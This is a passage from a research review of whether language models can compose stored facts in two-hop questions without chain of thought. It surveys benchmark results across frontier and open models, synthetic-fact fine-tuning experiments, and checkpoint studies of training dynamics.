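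The Gemini results are more uncertain because users cannot switch off the model's written reasoning. Greenblatt discouraged it by showing Gemini 20 solved examples and starting its reply himself, and he marked any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. This unusual setup may have lowered the scores, or raised them if Gemini sometimes reasoned and the service relaying its replies left the reasoning out. He puts the chance that something like this greatly inflated the results at a little under 10%. The low four-hop scores support his estimate, since Gemini should have done much better on those questions if it had been writing out its steps. He also capped replies at 20 tokens, and raising the cap made little difference.

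Surprisingly, Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 knows the single facts, and it follows two- and three-hop chains without error when the prompt repeats the question and supplies the facts in lookup tables. Its weakness is therefore in chaining facts that it has to retrieve from its weights. The reason is unknown, but this result shows that latent composition doesn't always improve with a model's general ability. Scores also varied with the choice of facts, and using better-known ones did not help every model.

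### Independent lookups and lookups in sequence

Greenblatt also tested Leo Gao's January 2023 suggestion that language models would continue to struggle to compose facts without chain of thought. Gao's test was to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

This question needs two facts that don't depend on each other, so the model can retrieve 92 and 76 at the same time and then add them. Gao's harder question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, so the model must find the sum before it can look up the element. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts.

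Greenblatt built larger sets of both kinds of question because a single question can be unusually easy or hard. The figures below are for Opus 4.5, with the question repeated five times, and Gemini 3 Pro, with filler.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two looked-up numbers | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Name the element whose atomic number is the sum | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Opus 4.5 can name the element for each atomic number, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain its fall from 85.7% to 7.3%. The small transformer that Wang and colleagues trained showed a similar contrast. It learned to compare two values looked up separately, even for facts it had seen only on their own, but it could not use such facts as second hops. Pretrained models also seem to do better when lookups are independent than when one depends on the result of another.

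This is modest evidence that the ordering of difficulty transfers. The cause may still differ, because any extra step could make a question harder, and the two sets of questions draw on slightly different facts. When Greenblatt compared longer sums with chains of the same number of lookups, models did better on the sums, but by less than he had expected.

Scores on the sums can also depend a lot on the prompt. Without solved examples, Opus 4.5 got 64.7% of the sums right when the prompt gave the question once and 84.7% when it repeated the question five times. A low score under a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

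### Open models and GPT-6 Astra

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied how filler affects open-weight models. In one task, the model has to identify a place or element, such as the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, and give the last letter of its name. On 637 such questions, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%.

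These figures are not directly comparable to Gemini 3 Pro's, although they look better. The second step here is spelling rather than recalling another fact about the world, and a letter is much easier to guess than a Nobel laureate. On sums of two looked-up numbers, the same models did far worse than Gemini 3 Pro had done on Greenblatt's version. DeepSeek V3 scored 21.1% without filler and 24.1% with it, while Kimi K2 scored 27.3% and 35.6%. Combining facts is therefore not easy for every large model, even when each fact can be looked up independently. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong with filler, its internal states still contained both numbers but not their total, so it had usually retrieved the facts but failed to combine them.

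Brauer and colleagues note that an earlier study found no benefit from replacing commercial models' chain of thought with dots. The ability to use filler may therefore be fairly new, and it isn't universal. Qwen 3 480B, another large open model, gained only slightly on the letter questions (from 43% to 47%) and not at all on addition.

The newest figures are from September 2026, when Rohan Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 prompts he wrote. He told both models to answer immediately and ran each prompt at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 runs per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

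Four of the prompts ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. An international airport is named after the inventor, and the prompts differ in how many steps it takes to find the city the airport serves.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| Farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
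| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Few international airports are named after inventors, so the words "inventor" and "airport" might suggest the right person without the city. Subramani accepts that Astra may sometimes skip a step this way, but he thinks this is unlikely for most of the questions. The falling scores partly support him, because a longer route to the city should matter less if Astra relied only on the end of the question. The extra words themselves might lower the scores, though.

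Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five hops when at least one requires a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for Sol. This estimate is much rougher than Greenblatt's finding. Running one prompt twenty times shows how reliably a model answers that prompt, but it doesn't replace testing twenty different questions. Subramani did not systematically check for shortcuts, and he suggests that someone should add error bars and try more models. His main safeguard is that he made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training.

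The cause of Astra's lead is also in dispute. Subramani assumes that the model is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once before it answers. He hypothesizes that looping greatly helps hidden step-by-step reasoning, perhaps because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in the early layers. He says that OpenAI credits the model's greater intelligence rather than its looping, and objects that this explanation lacks a specific mechanism. Raschka, a machine-learning writer, treats the accounts of Astra's architecture as rumours. If Astra is looped, its scores would fit the finding that small models which share weights between layers can learn to compose OOD facts, but would be weaker evidence about the ordinary transformers in most of the small-model studies.

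### Higher scores with no identified cause

Latent composition exists in pretrained models. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of questions correctly, far above the 5% that guessing could achieve, on questions where direct links between subject and answer should be rare. This rules out the most pessimistic reading of the small-model results, that a transformer trained on ordinary text would never learn to chain facts stored in its weights.

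The ability also varies by type of fact, and it rarely resembles either extreme seen in the small models, which eventually answered nearly all questions about ID facts and none that needed an OOD fact as the second hop. An average between these extremes could still hide the same pattern if some natural facts behave like ID facts and others like OOD facts. But Astra answered one repeated question correctly 62% of the time, which shows that success can be partial even for a single chain, so dividing facts into usable and unusable probably doesn't fully explain the results.

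Scores rose a great deal from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, as several of the earlier predictions would suggest. Later models may have trained for longer, seen more facts in combination, had more layers, used a different architecture or simply known more facts. Developers change many of these things at once and disclose few of the changes, so comparing generations cannot separate the causes. The reversal between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 makes general progress a less convincing explanation.

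These tests also don't settle the most demanding prediction, that a model cannot use a fact as a second hop if the fact never served as one in training. Gemini 3 Pro may never have seen a text that connects Tesla's age at death to radon, but it has probably seen others that get the number 86 from a different fact and then name the element with that atomic number. To test the prediction, researchers need facts whose whole training history they know.

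## Synthetic facts taught to pretrained models

Researchers can create such facts by inventing them and fine-tuning a pretrained model on them, since they then know every training sentence that contains each fact. Experiments of this kind contradict the strict form of the third prediction, that a fact cannot serve as a second hop unless it did so in training. Pretrained models can use a newly taught fact as a second hop when the bridge entity is familiar, such as London, although they do better when the new fact is the first hop. When the bridge entity was also invented, the models performed at chance after standard fine-tuning.

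### Two invented facts and an invented link

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one of them, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. For 450 chains, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with chain of thought. For the other 243, it contained only the two single facts, in separate documents. They tested the models on the two-hop questions about those 243 chains.

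Every question and answer was written in 30 ways using templates, for a total of 68,580 training examples. The researchers fine-tuned four models with a single pass over these examples: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and could combine them with chain of thought. GPT-4o was worse at combining them than GPT-4o-mini, possibly because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works.

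Without chain of thought, all four models stayed at chance. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss can show a slightly raised probability for the right city even if the model never ranks it first. But the loss was nearly the same on correct answers as on answers shuffled between questions. Llama also stayed at chance when the researchers removed either the chain-of-thought examples or all the two-hop examples from training.

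The small-model findings predict this failure. No composed training example contains either fact of a test question, so both are OOD facts, and small transformers never learned to answer such questions.

The storage argument also predicts this result. The 450 demonstrated chains supply 900 single facts and 450 composed ones, so φ is only 0.5, compared with 7.2 in the usual small-model setup. Composing requires a second copy of each second-hop fact, which adds 450 items, as many as memorizing the composed facts would, so it saves no space. In small models, weight decay is what favours the more economical solution, but Llama and Qwen were fine-tuned without it. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed ratio may have given the models too little reason to learn composition. The result therefore agrees with the third prediction but is a weak test of it, since the models could have failed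 for several other reasons.

The choice of names may also have made the task harder. For convenience, the researchers used names that are single tokens in Llama's vocabulary, so the invented people include Hay, View and Walking, and the cities include Showing and Active. These words are common in Llama's pretraining data, but not as names of people or cities. To use Hay as a bridge entity, the model has to retrieve what it learned about a person from two facts, rather than what it learned about dried grass in pretraining. Nobody has tested whether this matters, but it is a clear difference from a bridge entity such as Michelle.

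### Two attempts at a repair

Balesni and colleagues then tried to remove two possible causes of the failure. One was the order of storage, since a model can't use a fact from a layer it has already passed. They trained Llama 3 in stages and restricted which layers could change, to make it store first-hop facts in earlier layers than second-hop facts. The loss on direct two-hop answers fell slightly but remained close to chance. Training in stages also damaged the model's recall of single facts and its answers with chain of thought, so the test did not fully isolate the effect of storage order.

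The other possible cause was that the model never identified the bridge entity. The researchers added a second training objective that rewarded the model for representing Hay internally while it processed a question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse. One version rewarded internal states that resembled the one that makes the model output "Hay", and the other rewarded states that resembled the model's representation of "Hay" as input.

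Neither version helped. The model satisfied the new objective on its training questions but did little better than chance on the test questions. It had apparently memorized which name to represent for each training question instead of learning to look the name up.

This failure comes earlier in the process than the one in small transformers, which do find the bridge entity on OOD questions. The data format may explain the difference. In the small-model setup, a composed question starts with the same two tokens as its first fact, but a two-hop question in English may start differently from every sentence that stated that fact.

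The extra objective also addressed only part of the problem. Balesni and colleagues point out that it rewarded the model for finding the bridge entity but not for using it in another lookup.

### Facts that appear together

Llama 3 8B answered some of the test questions directly when both facts of a chain always appeared in the same training document. Adding sentences between the two facts about the couple's heights and love of climbing made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the loss was still better than chance.

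Balesni and colleagues count this as composition, but their own explanation suggests that the model may be taking a shortcut. When Russ and Showing appear in the same document, training can link them directly, and the model may not use Hay to answer. SOCRATES excludes questions whose subject and answer appear in the same document for this reason. The experiment shows how a pretrained model could learn to answer two-hop questions about facts that often appear together, but it isn't good evidence that the model performs two lookups.

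Llama could also answer some questions without fine-tuning if the prompt supplied the facts, mixed with those of ten other chains. Some models of the same size fail even at this easier task. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion weights, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens. The models were given three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a birth year that could be worked out only by using one of those statements. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing.

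Models do much better when they can write out the reasoning steps. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on questions about fictional facts given in the prompt. Their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, then scored 56% to 131% higher than before on real-world multi-hop questions. Training on fictional facts can therefore improve reasoning about real ones, at least when the facts are in the prompt and the model writes out its reasoning.

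### An invented first hop and a natural second hop

In their last experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only the first of the two facts needed to answer each question. They taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala. The second fact, such as who created Scala, was one the model had already learned. They then asked who created Nadia's favourite language or when it was released. Their training data contained no two-hop examples.

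They built 17 datasets of this kind, with about 20 invented facts each, and tested 63 types of question. Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and correctly answered about 65% of the questions about the real entities. On two-hop questions without chain of thought, its accuracy averaged roughly 20%. If it succeeded only on questions whose second fact it knew, it got about 30% of those right. Accuracy varied widely with the type of bridge entity and the type of answer.

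No text connects Nadia with the creator of Scala, so Llama can't have memorized the answers or linked the two names directly. Its loss on the correct answers was also well below its loss on shuffled answers. This is strong evidence of latent composition, although 20% is a low score.

The result led the researchers to revise their 2024 conjecture that language models lack a general ability to combine facts internally. They had supported it with real-world questions, on which Llama 3.1 405B scored 0% without chain of thought in about half of the question categories, even though it knew the single facts. In the 2025 version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, they conclude that models can compose two separately learned facts if one of them comes from pretraining. They also warn that success on real-world questions may come from memorized answers or from facts that appeared in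 the same document, and that failure on invented facts may result from the experiment's design.

They call the contrast between the two tests surprising and leave it unexplained. In preliminary checks, the learning rate, the number of passes and the use of paraphrases did not account for it.

Comparing these results with the small-model results suggests an explanation that Balesni and colleagues do not propose. Ye and colleagues found that a small transformer can eventually use an OOD fact as the first hop if the second hop is an ID fact. Here, Nadia's favourite language would be the OOD fact, and the creator of Scala would be the ID fact because some pretraining text has probably used it as the second step of a longer chain. This explanation is uncertain, partly because nobody has checked how pretraining text used these facts. The small model also needed very long training before it could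 use an OOD fact as the first hop, while Llama needed only 20 passes over about 20 facts. Pretraining may already have done the slow part of the learning.

A rival explanation is that a familiar bridge entity matters more than whether the second fact has served as a second hop. Scala also differs from Hay in that it appears in many pretraining sentences, sometimes as the word to predict and sometimes as the subject. The model may therefore have formed a single representation of Scala that works both as the result of one lookup and as the start of the next. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) offers some support for this. It uses a repetition task to test for an "identity bridge", a mapping from an entity to itself, and reports that pretrained models have already learned one.

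Either way, being able to recall the natural fact is probably not enough. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which help a model generalize from new training, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. Facts were more likely to be active if they could be read easily from the model's internal states with a simple linear formula before fine-tuning. This measure predicted a fact's usefulness better than recall did, even after controlling for how common the subject was. The study tested statistical inferences instead of two-hop questions, but a similar difference among natural facts could partly explain why Llama's accuracy was so uneven.

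### The reverse case

The two explanations predict different results when the first hop is a natural fact and the second is an invented one. If the second fact must have already served as a second hop, the model should fail, because the invented fact is new. If a familiar bridge entity is enough, the model should succeed.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested both arrangements, mainly on OLMo-7B, an early member of the Olmo family. They paired 20 invented people with 20 real cities at random and fine-tuned the model on one kind of sentence at a time:

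- New first hop: the model learned that "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then had to name the language that people speak in John Doe's city.
- New second hop: the model learned that "The mayor of London is John Doe" and then had to name the mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge.

Neither kind of training included a composed fact. Feng and colleagues measured where the model ranked the correct answer among the 20 possible ones, counting from zero. A perfect model has a mean rank of 0, and guessing gives about 9.5. They also repeated the training with some of the model's 32 layers frozen, so that those layers could not store the new facts.

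| Layers that fine-tuning could change | Mean rank, new first hop | Mean rank, new second hop |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Only the last 8 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the first 24 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| None | 9.25 | 9.50 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the model ranked the correct answer first every time when the new fact was the first hop. When the new fact was the second hop, the correct answer's mean rank was 1.80, still far better than guessing. This contradicts the third prediction as stated, because the model used the new fact as a second hop after seeing it only on its own.

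A mean rank is less informative than an accuracy score. A mean of 1.80 could arise if the model ranked most answers slightly too low, or if it ranked about four-fifths of them first and guessed the rest. It also can't be compared with Llama's 20%, because Llama wasn't limited to 20 possible answers.

The layer experiments support one part of the small-model account, Wang and colleagues' argument that a fact needs a copy in the upper layers to serve as a second hop. In OLMo-7B, a new fact worked as a second hop when only the last 8 layers could store it, and mostly failed when only the first 24 could. The reverse was true for first hops. The model recalled the single facts perfectly in every case where some layers could change, so testing recall alone would not have revealed the difference.

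Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model on the facts and then reset the last 8 layers to their original weights. The model still recalled the facts almost perfectly, but its mean rank on second-hop questions worsened from 1.80 to 6.30. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore stored copies of the facts in the upper layers, where the model could use them for the second hop, without training on any composed examples. Small transformers trained from scratch on isolated facts did not form such copies.

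Two other studies are consistent with these findings. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) found that models retrieve the second hop from deeper layers than they use for a single fact. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* found that models can retrieve fine-tuned facts either while processing the entity's name or at the last token before the answer.

The evidence for the reverse case is limited to 20 cities and one sentence pattern. The landmarks are so closely tied to their cities that "the city that contains Tower Bridge" may be little more than another name for London, which would make the question closer to one hop than two. One landmark, N Seoul Tower, has its city in its name. A stricter test would use a harder first hop, such as the city where a particular scientist was born.

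The effect also depends on the training settings. At a higher learning rate, OLMo-7B still learned the facts but was much worse at using them in two-hop questions. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, and each needed its own learning rate. Each could use new facts as first hops under at least one setting. They did worse when the new facts were second hops, although the correct answer still rose substantially in rank in every run. The asymmetry between first and second hops therefore appears in pretrained models too, but as a difference in degree.

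### What is left of the third prediction

The evidence is still consistent with the weaker version of the prediction, that a model can use a fact as a second hop if training presents it in the same form as facts the model has learned to compose. "The mayor of London is John Doe" has the same form as many sentences about real mayors, and pretraining text probably also mentions some of those mayors in composed facts. However, this version is hard to refute, because nearly any ordinary sentence about a familiar entity has a form that the model has already seen in training.

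Another experiment by Feng and colleagues shows that composed examples still matter when the second hop is a relation the model had not seen before. They paired each of the 20 cities with an animal, such as Tokyo with the tiger, but never stated the pairings directly. They trained the model only on sentences that link a person to a city with a made-up verb, "dax", and sentences that link the same person to the city's animal with another made-up verb. They then taught the model the cities of 20 new people and tested whether it could name those people's animals.

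It could if the original training had presented the people's cities before their animals, or had mixed the two kinds of sentence. When all the animals came first, the model learned the training data equally well but did much worse on the new people. Feng and colleagues attribute this to what the model has already learned when it is trained on a composed fact. If it has learned that John Doe's city is Tokyo, it can learn to get from Tokyo to the tiger. Otherwise, it can only memorize that John Doe goes with the tiger.

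To check this, they took the change in weights from training on the animal sentences and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. The copy's mean rank for the animals that matched its own cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, the weight change came from a model that had learned the animals without the cities, and the mean rank was 8.38. The model had therefore mostly learned a way to get from cities to animals that also worked when the people were paired with other cities. The copy also somewhat preferred the original animals, so the model had memorized them to some extent.

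This affects φ, which counts composed facts but ignores their order. During the small models' long training, nearly every composed fact reappears after the model has learned the two single facts it combines. In pretraining, a composed fact may appear only once, before the model has learned either single fact.

The results now cover four combinations. In the table, "real" means that the model knew the entity or fact from pretraining.

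| First hop | Bridge entity | Second hop | Second-hop fact used in composed training examples? | Composition without chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Invented | Invented | No | None |
| Invented | Real | Real | Probably | About 20% accuracy in Llama 3 8B; mean rank 0.00 in OLMo-7B |
| Real | Real | Invented | No | Mean rank 1.80 in OLMo-7B |
| Invented | Real | Invented | Yes | Yes, unless the composed facts all came first |

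The bridge entity was familiar in every success but not in the one complete failure. This favours the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because the failure also differs from the successes in its entity names, question wording and training settings. The missing experiment would train a model on many varied sentences about an invented bridge entity before teaching it the two facts. If familiarity with the bridge matters, composition should improve even though both facts are new.

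### Whether fine-tuned facts are a fair test

One objection to all these experiments is that a model may store fine-tuned facts differently from facts it learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues reply that they trained on 30 wordings of each fact and that the models could reason about the facts with chain of thought, so the models had learned more than fixed sentences. They also point to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer questions that start from B. Researchers have found it in both fine-tuned and pretrained models, which suggests that the two kinds of fact have something in common.

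The first reply shows that the models learned the facts, but not that they stored them where a second hop could use them. The layer experiments of Feng and colleagues show that a model can learn a fact without storing it there. The second reply is even weaker, because two kinds of fact can share one limitation and differ in others.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports direct evidence of a difference. After fine-tuning had changed a person's country, a model could state the new country but answered two-hop questions as if the person still lived in the old one. The second hop reads the bridge entity, here the country, from the middle layers, and the model's state there was no closer to the new country than before fine-tuning. When the researchers inserted the model's own representation of the new country there, the second hop largely recovered. So the model could still perform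 the second hop, but fine-tuning had stored the new fact too near the output for that hop to use it.

This is hard to reconcile with OLMo-7B's perfect ranking of new first hops. The results may differ because the invented residents of Tokyo had no earlier city to displace, whereas the middle layers still represented the edited person's old country. The training settings could also matter, given how sensitive the other results were to the learning rate.

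The same study introduces a training method, LEGIBLE, that aims to store new facts in a form the second hop can use. The researchers report that models trained with it overcome the failure on Balesni and colleagues' benchmark. If other teams reproduce this result, the original failure came from ordinary fine-tuning rather than a limit of the models.

Pretraining might not have made the same facts usable either. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) found that models pretrained from scratch on invented biographies could memorize every fact and still be unable to answer questions about them when the wording had not varied enough. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat the failure with two invented facts as evidence about natural ones. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the successes, because a model that composes a fact after a few passes of fine-tuning is able to do so, however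 it came to store the fact.

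## Training length

The first of the five predictions was that a pretrained model's accuracy on two-hop questions would keep rising after its accuracy on the single facts had levelled off. The available studies don't clearly show this. OLMo 7B usually learned both facts before it could combine them, but it combined so few pairs that the researchers could not measure a delay. In Olmo 3, a newer and larger model, accuracy on a related kind of question rose and fell between saved versions instead of rising steadily.

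### Passes, appearances and steps

Wang and colleagues report the length of training in steps. Their appendix gives a limit of 96 hours per run but no number of passes, so the pass counts here, including the earlier figure of more than 1,100, are calculated from the steps and assume that training draws every item equally often. At φ = 7.2 and 512 items per step, the model fitted its 313,600 training items after about 23 passes and needed about 1,140 before it answered nearly all unseen ID questions.

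The same arithmetic shows how often a particular fact appears in training. In one pass, an average ID fact appears once on its own, 7.2 times as a first hop and 7.2 times as a second hop, or 15.4 times in total. The last two columns of the table use this calculation.

| Stage of training | Steps | Passes | Appearances of an average ID fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 7.2, training data fitted | 14,000 | 23 | 350 |
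| φ = 7.2, unseen ID questions nearly all correct | about 700,000 | 1,140 | 17,600 |
| φ = 18, 96.7% of unseen ID questions correct | at most 25,000 | at most 18 | at most 650 |

At φ = 18 the model needed fewer than 20 passes, so even small transformers don't always need a thousand.

How pretraining compares in length with the small model's training depends on the unit. Pretraining makes far fewer passes over its data, since most documents are used only once or a few times. A famous fact may appear almost as many times in pretraining as a fact does in the small model's training, but an obscure one appears far fewer times. The number of steps is similar, at 557,000 for OLMo 7B and about 700,000 for the small model.

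Nobody has established which unit of training length matters for composition. Under the storage argument, both steps and repetition should matter to some extent, because weight decay acts at every step and the model has to memorize its composed facts first. The small model is trained on each composed fact more than a thousand times in the same form, whereas a pretrained model may encounter the fact that Barack's wife was born in 1964 only once.

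It is also harder to say when a pretrained model has finished memorizing. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, point out that a model may accurately predict a document it has not yet read, because it has learned from similar text. Good predictions on a training document therefore don't show that the model has memorized it. A pretrained model also learns different facts at different times, so there is no single moment at which the long second phase could begin.

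### What a test would have to show

Researchers can still test the prediction with checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. They would have to find questions that combine facts the model already recalls reliably on their own, and then see whether it starts to answer those questions at later checkpoints.

Average two-hop accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a model can combine any two facts as soon as it knows them. When it knows a random half of all facts, it will answer only a quarter of two-hop questions correctly, and when it knows 90%, it will answer 81%. Its two-hop accuracy lags behind its single-fact accuracy even though it has no difficulty with composition. Counting only the questions whose two facts the model knows avoids this problem.

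The prediction requires a delay between learning the facts and composing them that is long compared with the time the model took to learn the facts. Showing that the model learned the facts first is not enough either, because that would almost always happen even if composition followed immediately. A model that doesn't know who Barack's wife is, for example, can't work out her birth year.

### OLMo 7B through pretraining

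Yang and colleagues came closest to running this test. They tested 557 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, one for every 1,000 training steps, on SOCRATES questions. OLMo's developers published its training text in the order used in training, so Yang and colleagues could search all of it instead of relying on a stand-in collection. They kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same training sequence, and dropped any that the model might have guessed at any checkpoint.

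This left 110 questions for which the model got both single facts right at some point. It answered 13 of them (11.8%) correctly at some point. In 12 of the 13 cases, it first answered correctly only after it had learned both facts. In the case that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, the model began to recall the single facts after reading about each repeatedly, and began to answer the two-hop question later.

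They regard these cases as direct evidence that pretraining alone can produce latent composition, which seems right given how carefully they excluded shortcuts. They also say there are too few cases for quantitative analysis. The result is even weaker evidence for the prediction about training length, because it shows the order of events but not the typical delay between them, or whether recall of the single facts had already levelled off.

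The criterion was also lenient, because a question counted as a success if the model answered it correctly at any of the 557 checkpoints. In the thirteenth case, the model answered correctly before it had learned both facts, which suggests that the filters did not remove every lucky guess. The model never answered the other 97 questions correctly. Longer training might have helped, as it did for ID questions in the small models, or these facts might be like the small models' OOD facts, for which it did not help.

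A later rise in accuracy might also come from a stronger direct link between subject and answer. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* describes pretrained models fine-tuned only on single facts, then tested on prompts that leave out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of", which doesn't mention the author. Fine-tuning had raised the probability of the author's birthplace even for these prompts. Learning two separate facts can therefore strengthen the direct link even if the subject and answer never appear together in the text. Yang and colleagues' search would not detect such a link, although their check for guessing might catch some cases.

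### Accuracy that swings between checkpoints

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether improvement is steady at all. It tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 and of Apertus, another model whose developers publish its data and checkpoints. In one test, the prompt contains 90 to 102 questions and answers about the life of a historical figure, none of which identifies him by itself. For Adolf Hitler, these include his travelling alias, "Wolf", and his dog's name, Blondi. The model must then name him or answer a further question about him, such as who his doctor was.

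The question about the doctor resembles a two-hop question with Hitler as the bridge entity. The model infers the bridge entity from clues in the prompt instead of recalling it, but it still has to retrieve the doctor from its weights when the name "Hitler" hasn't appeared in the text.

From about 2 trillion tokens onward, the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 named Hitler correctly about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the further questions swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. This is close to the situation the first prediction describes, because the first step had levelled off while the second was still changing, although accuracy on the second step both rose and fell.

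Wen and colleagues call these swings "mode-hopping" and found them in several other tests. In one, the arithmetic examples in the prompt have the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the model has to work out the next sum instead of continuing the series. Olmo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

They ruled out several ordinary explanations:

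- The data mixture did not change. They used only the general phase of pretraining, which presents its text in random order.
- The checkpoints were not unstable in general. Scores on ten common benchmarks remained steady.
- The swings did not come from single training steps. One more step barely changed the model's answers, even with a very high learning rate.
- Averaging the weights of five checkpoints made the swings smaller but did not remove them.

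These checks are less conclusive for the question about the doctor. In most of the tests, Wen and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for a right and a wrong answer. They could not do this for the historical figures because those questions have no fixed wrong answers, so some of the variation may come from how the model worded its replies.

They suggest that a model has limited capacity, that general methods compete for it with crude ones learned earlier, and that the most recent training text determines which ones the model uses. In the small-model account, by contrast, the general solution gradually replaces memorization and then stays. The larger Olmo 3 generalized more often than the 7-billion-parameter version, so size seems to reduce the problem without removing it.

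If latent composition of stored facts swings in the same way, comparing an early checkpoint with a late one could show a gain or a loss depending on which two the researcher picks. Such swings would also help explain why OLMo 7B answered so few questions even once. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints on the distances from an unnamed city to known ones, the models' ability to name the city varied in the same irregular way. Studies that teach invented facts to a single version of a pretrained model may therefore give results that partly depend on when its developers stopped training.

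Something similar happened in one of the small models that Zhang and Chen trained to predict every token. It first got better at two-hop questions and then worse, while still recalling both facts. Repeated reading of its small training set is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the decline. When Zhang and Chen split the training signal into three parts and removed the two that depend on the particular training set, accuracy reached a higher peak but still declined afterwards. The decline might therefore also occur in pretraining, even if a model reads its data only once.

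### Delays in other skills

Two studies have looked for grokking in pretraining more broadly. Both report delays, but neither tested whether a model can combine facts.

Li and colleagues used ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training text as memorized from the point when the model began to predict it well and kept doing so until the end of training. They briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions, then compared memorization with scores on mathematics, code, commonsense questions and specialist questions.

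The scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized a good deal of text. Mathematics and code required much more memorized text than the two kinds of question answering did. The model memorized different groups of text at different times, and the groups it memorized later had longer delays. Li and colleagues conclude that grokking occurs in pretraining, but separately for each group of data.

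The evidence for a delay between memorizing training text and answering related questions is indirect. The researchers grouped test questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them consistently, so each group's accuracy was bound to jump at that checkpoint. They then matched these groups to groups of training text with similar content. The length of each delay therefore depends on the matching, and nothing shows that memorizing the text caused the later improvement. Even if it did, better scores on commonsense or specialist questions could just as easily come from knowing more facts as from combining them.

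*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) examines grammar in models with 35 to 130 million weights. It divides test items by how much relevant text the model has already been trained on, instead of using the usual split into training and test data. On five grammatical patterns, the models became accurate on familiar items before unfamiliar ones. This fits the idea that a delay can occur without repeated passes over the training data, though grammar may be a poor guide to facts. Researchers could apply the method to two-hop questions by comparing combinations of facts that the training text has already stated with combinations it has not, and measuring how much later the models become accurate on the second group.

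### Two-hop questions with the facts in the prompt

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* tests models with much more training, but on an easier kind of question. He trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion weights, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Some were transformers and others were linear models, which compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory. In his two-hop test, a model has to follow a statement that links two people born in the same year, and guessing is right 33.3% of the time.

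After 1 trillion tokens, every kind of model except the 8-billion-weight transformers scored within 5 points of that. Those transformers reached about 50% but lost most of their advantage when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the statements. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't follow the link, a score of 50% would mean they followed it in only about a quarter of cases.

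The models could find information in the prompt, so that was not their problem. When the prompt stated five birth years and asked for one of them, all the models scored at least 99.1% without background text, and transformers scored at least 99.5% with 500 tokens of it.

The prompt states every fact, so the test measures composition but not stored knowledge. This removes the obstacle that small-model studies emphasize, which is that the upper layers lack a copy of the second fact. A transformer can attend to the prompt from any layer, so the birth years are available whenever it has followed the link. The models still failed, which suggests that composition has to be learned as a separate skill and that a trillion tokens of ordinary text may not teach it.

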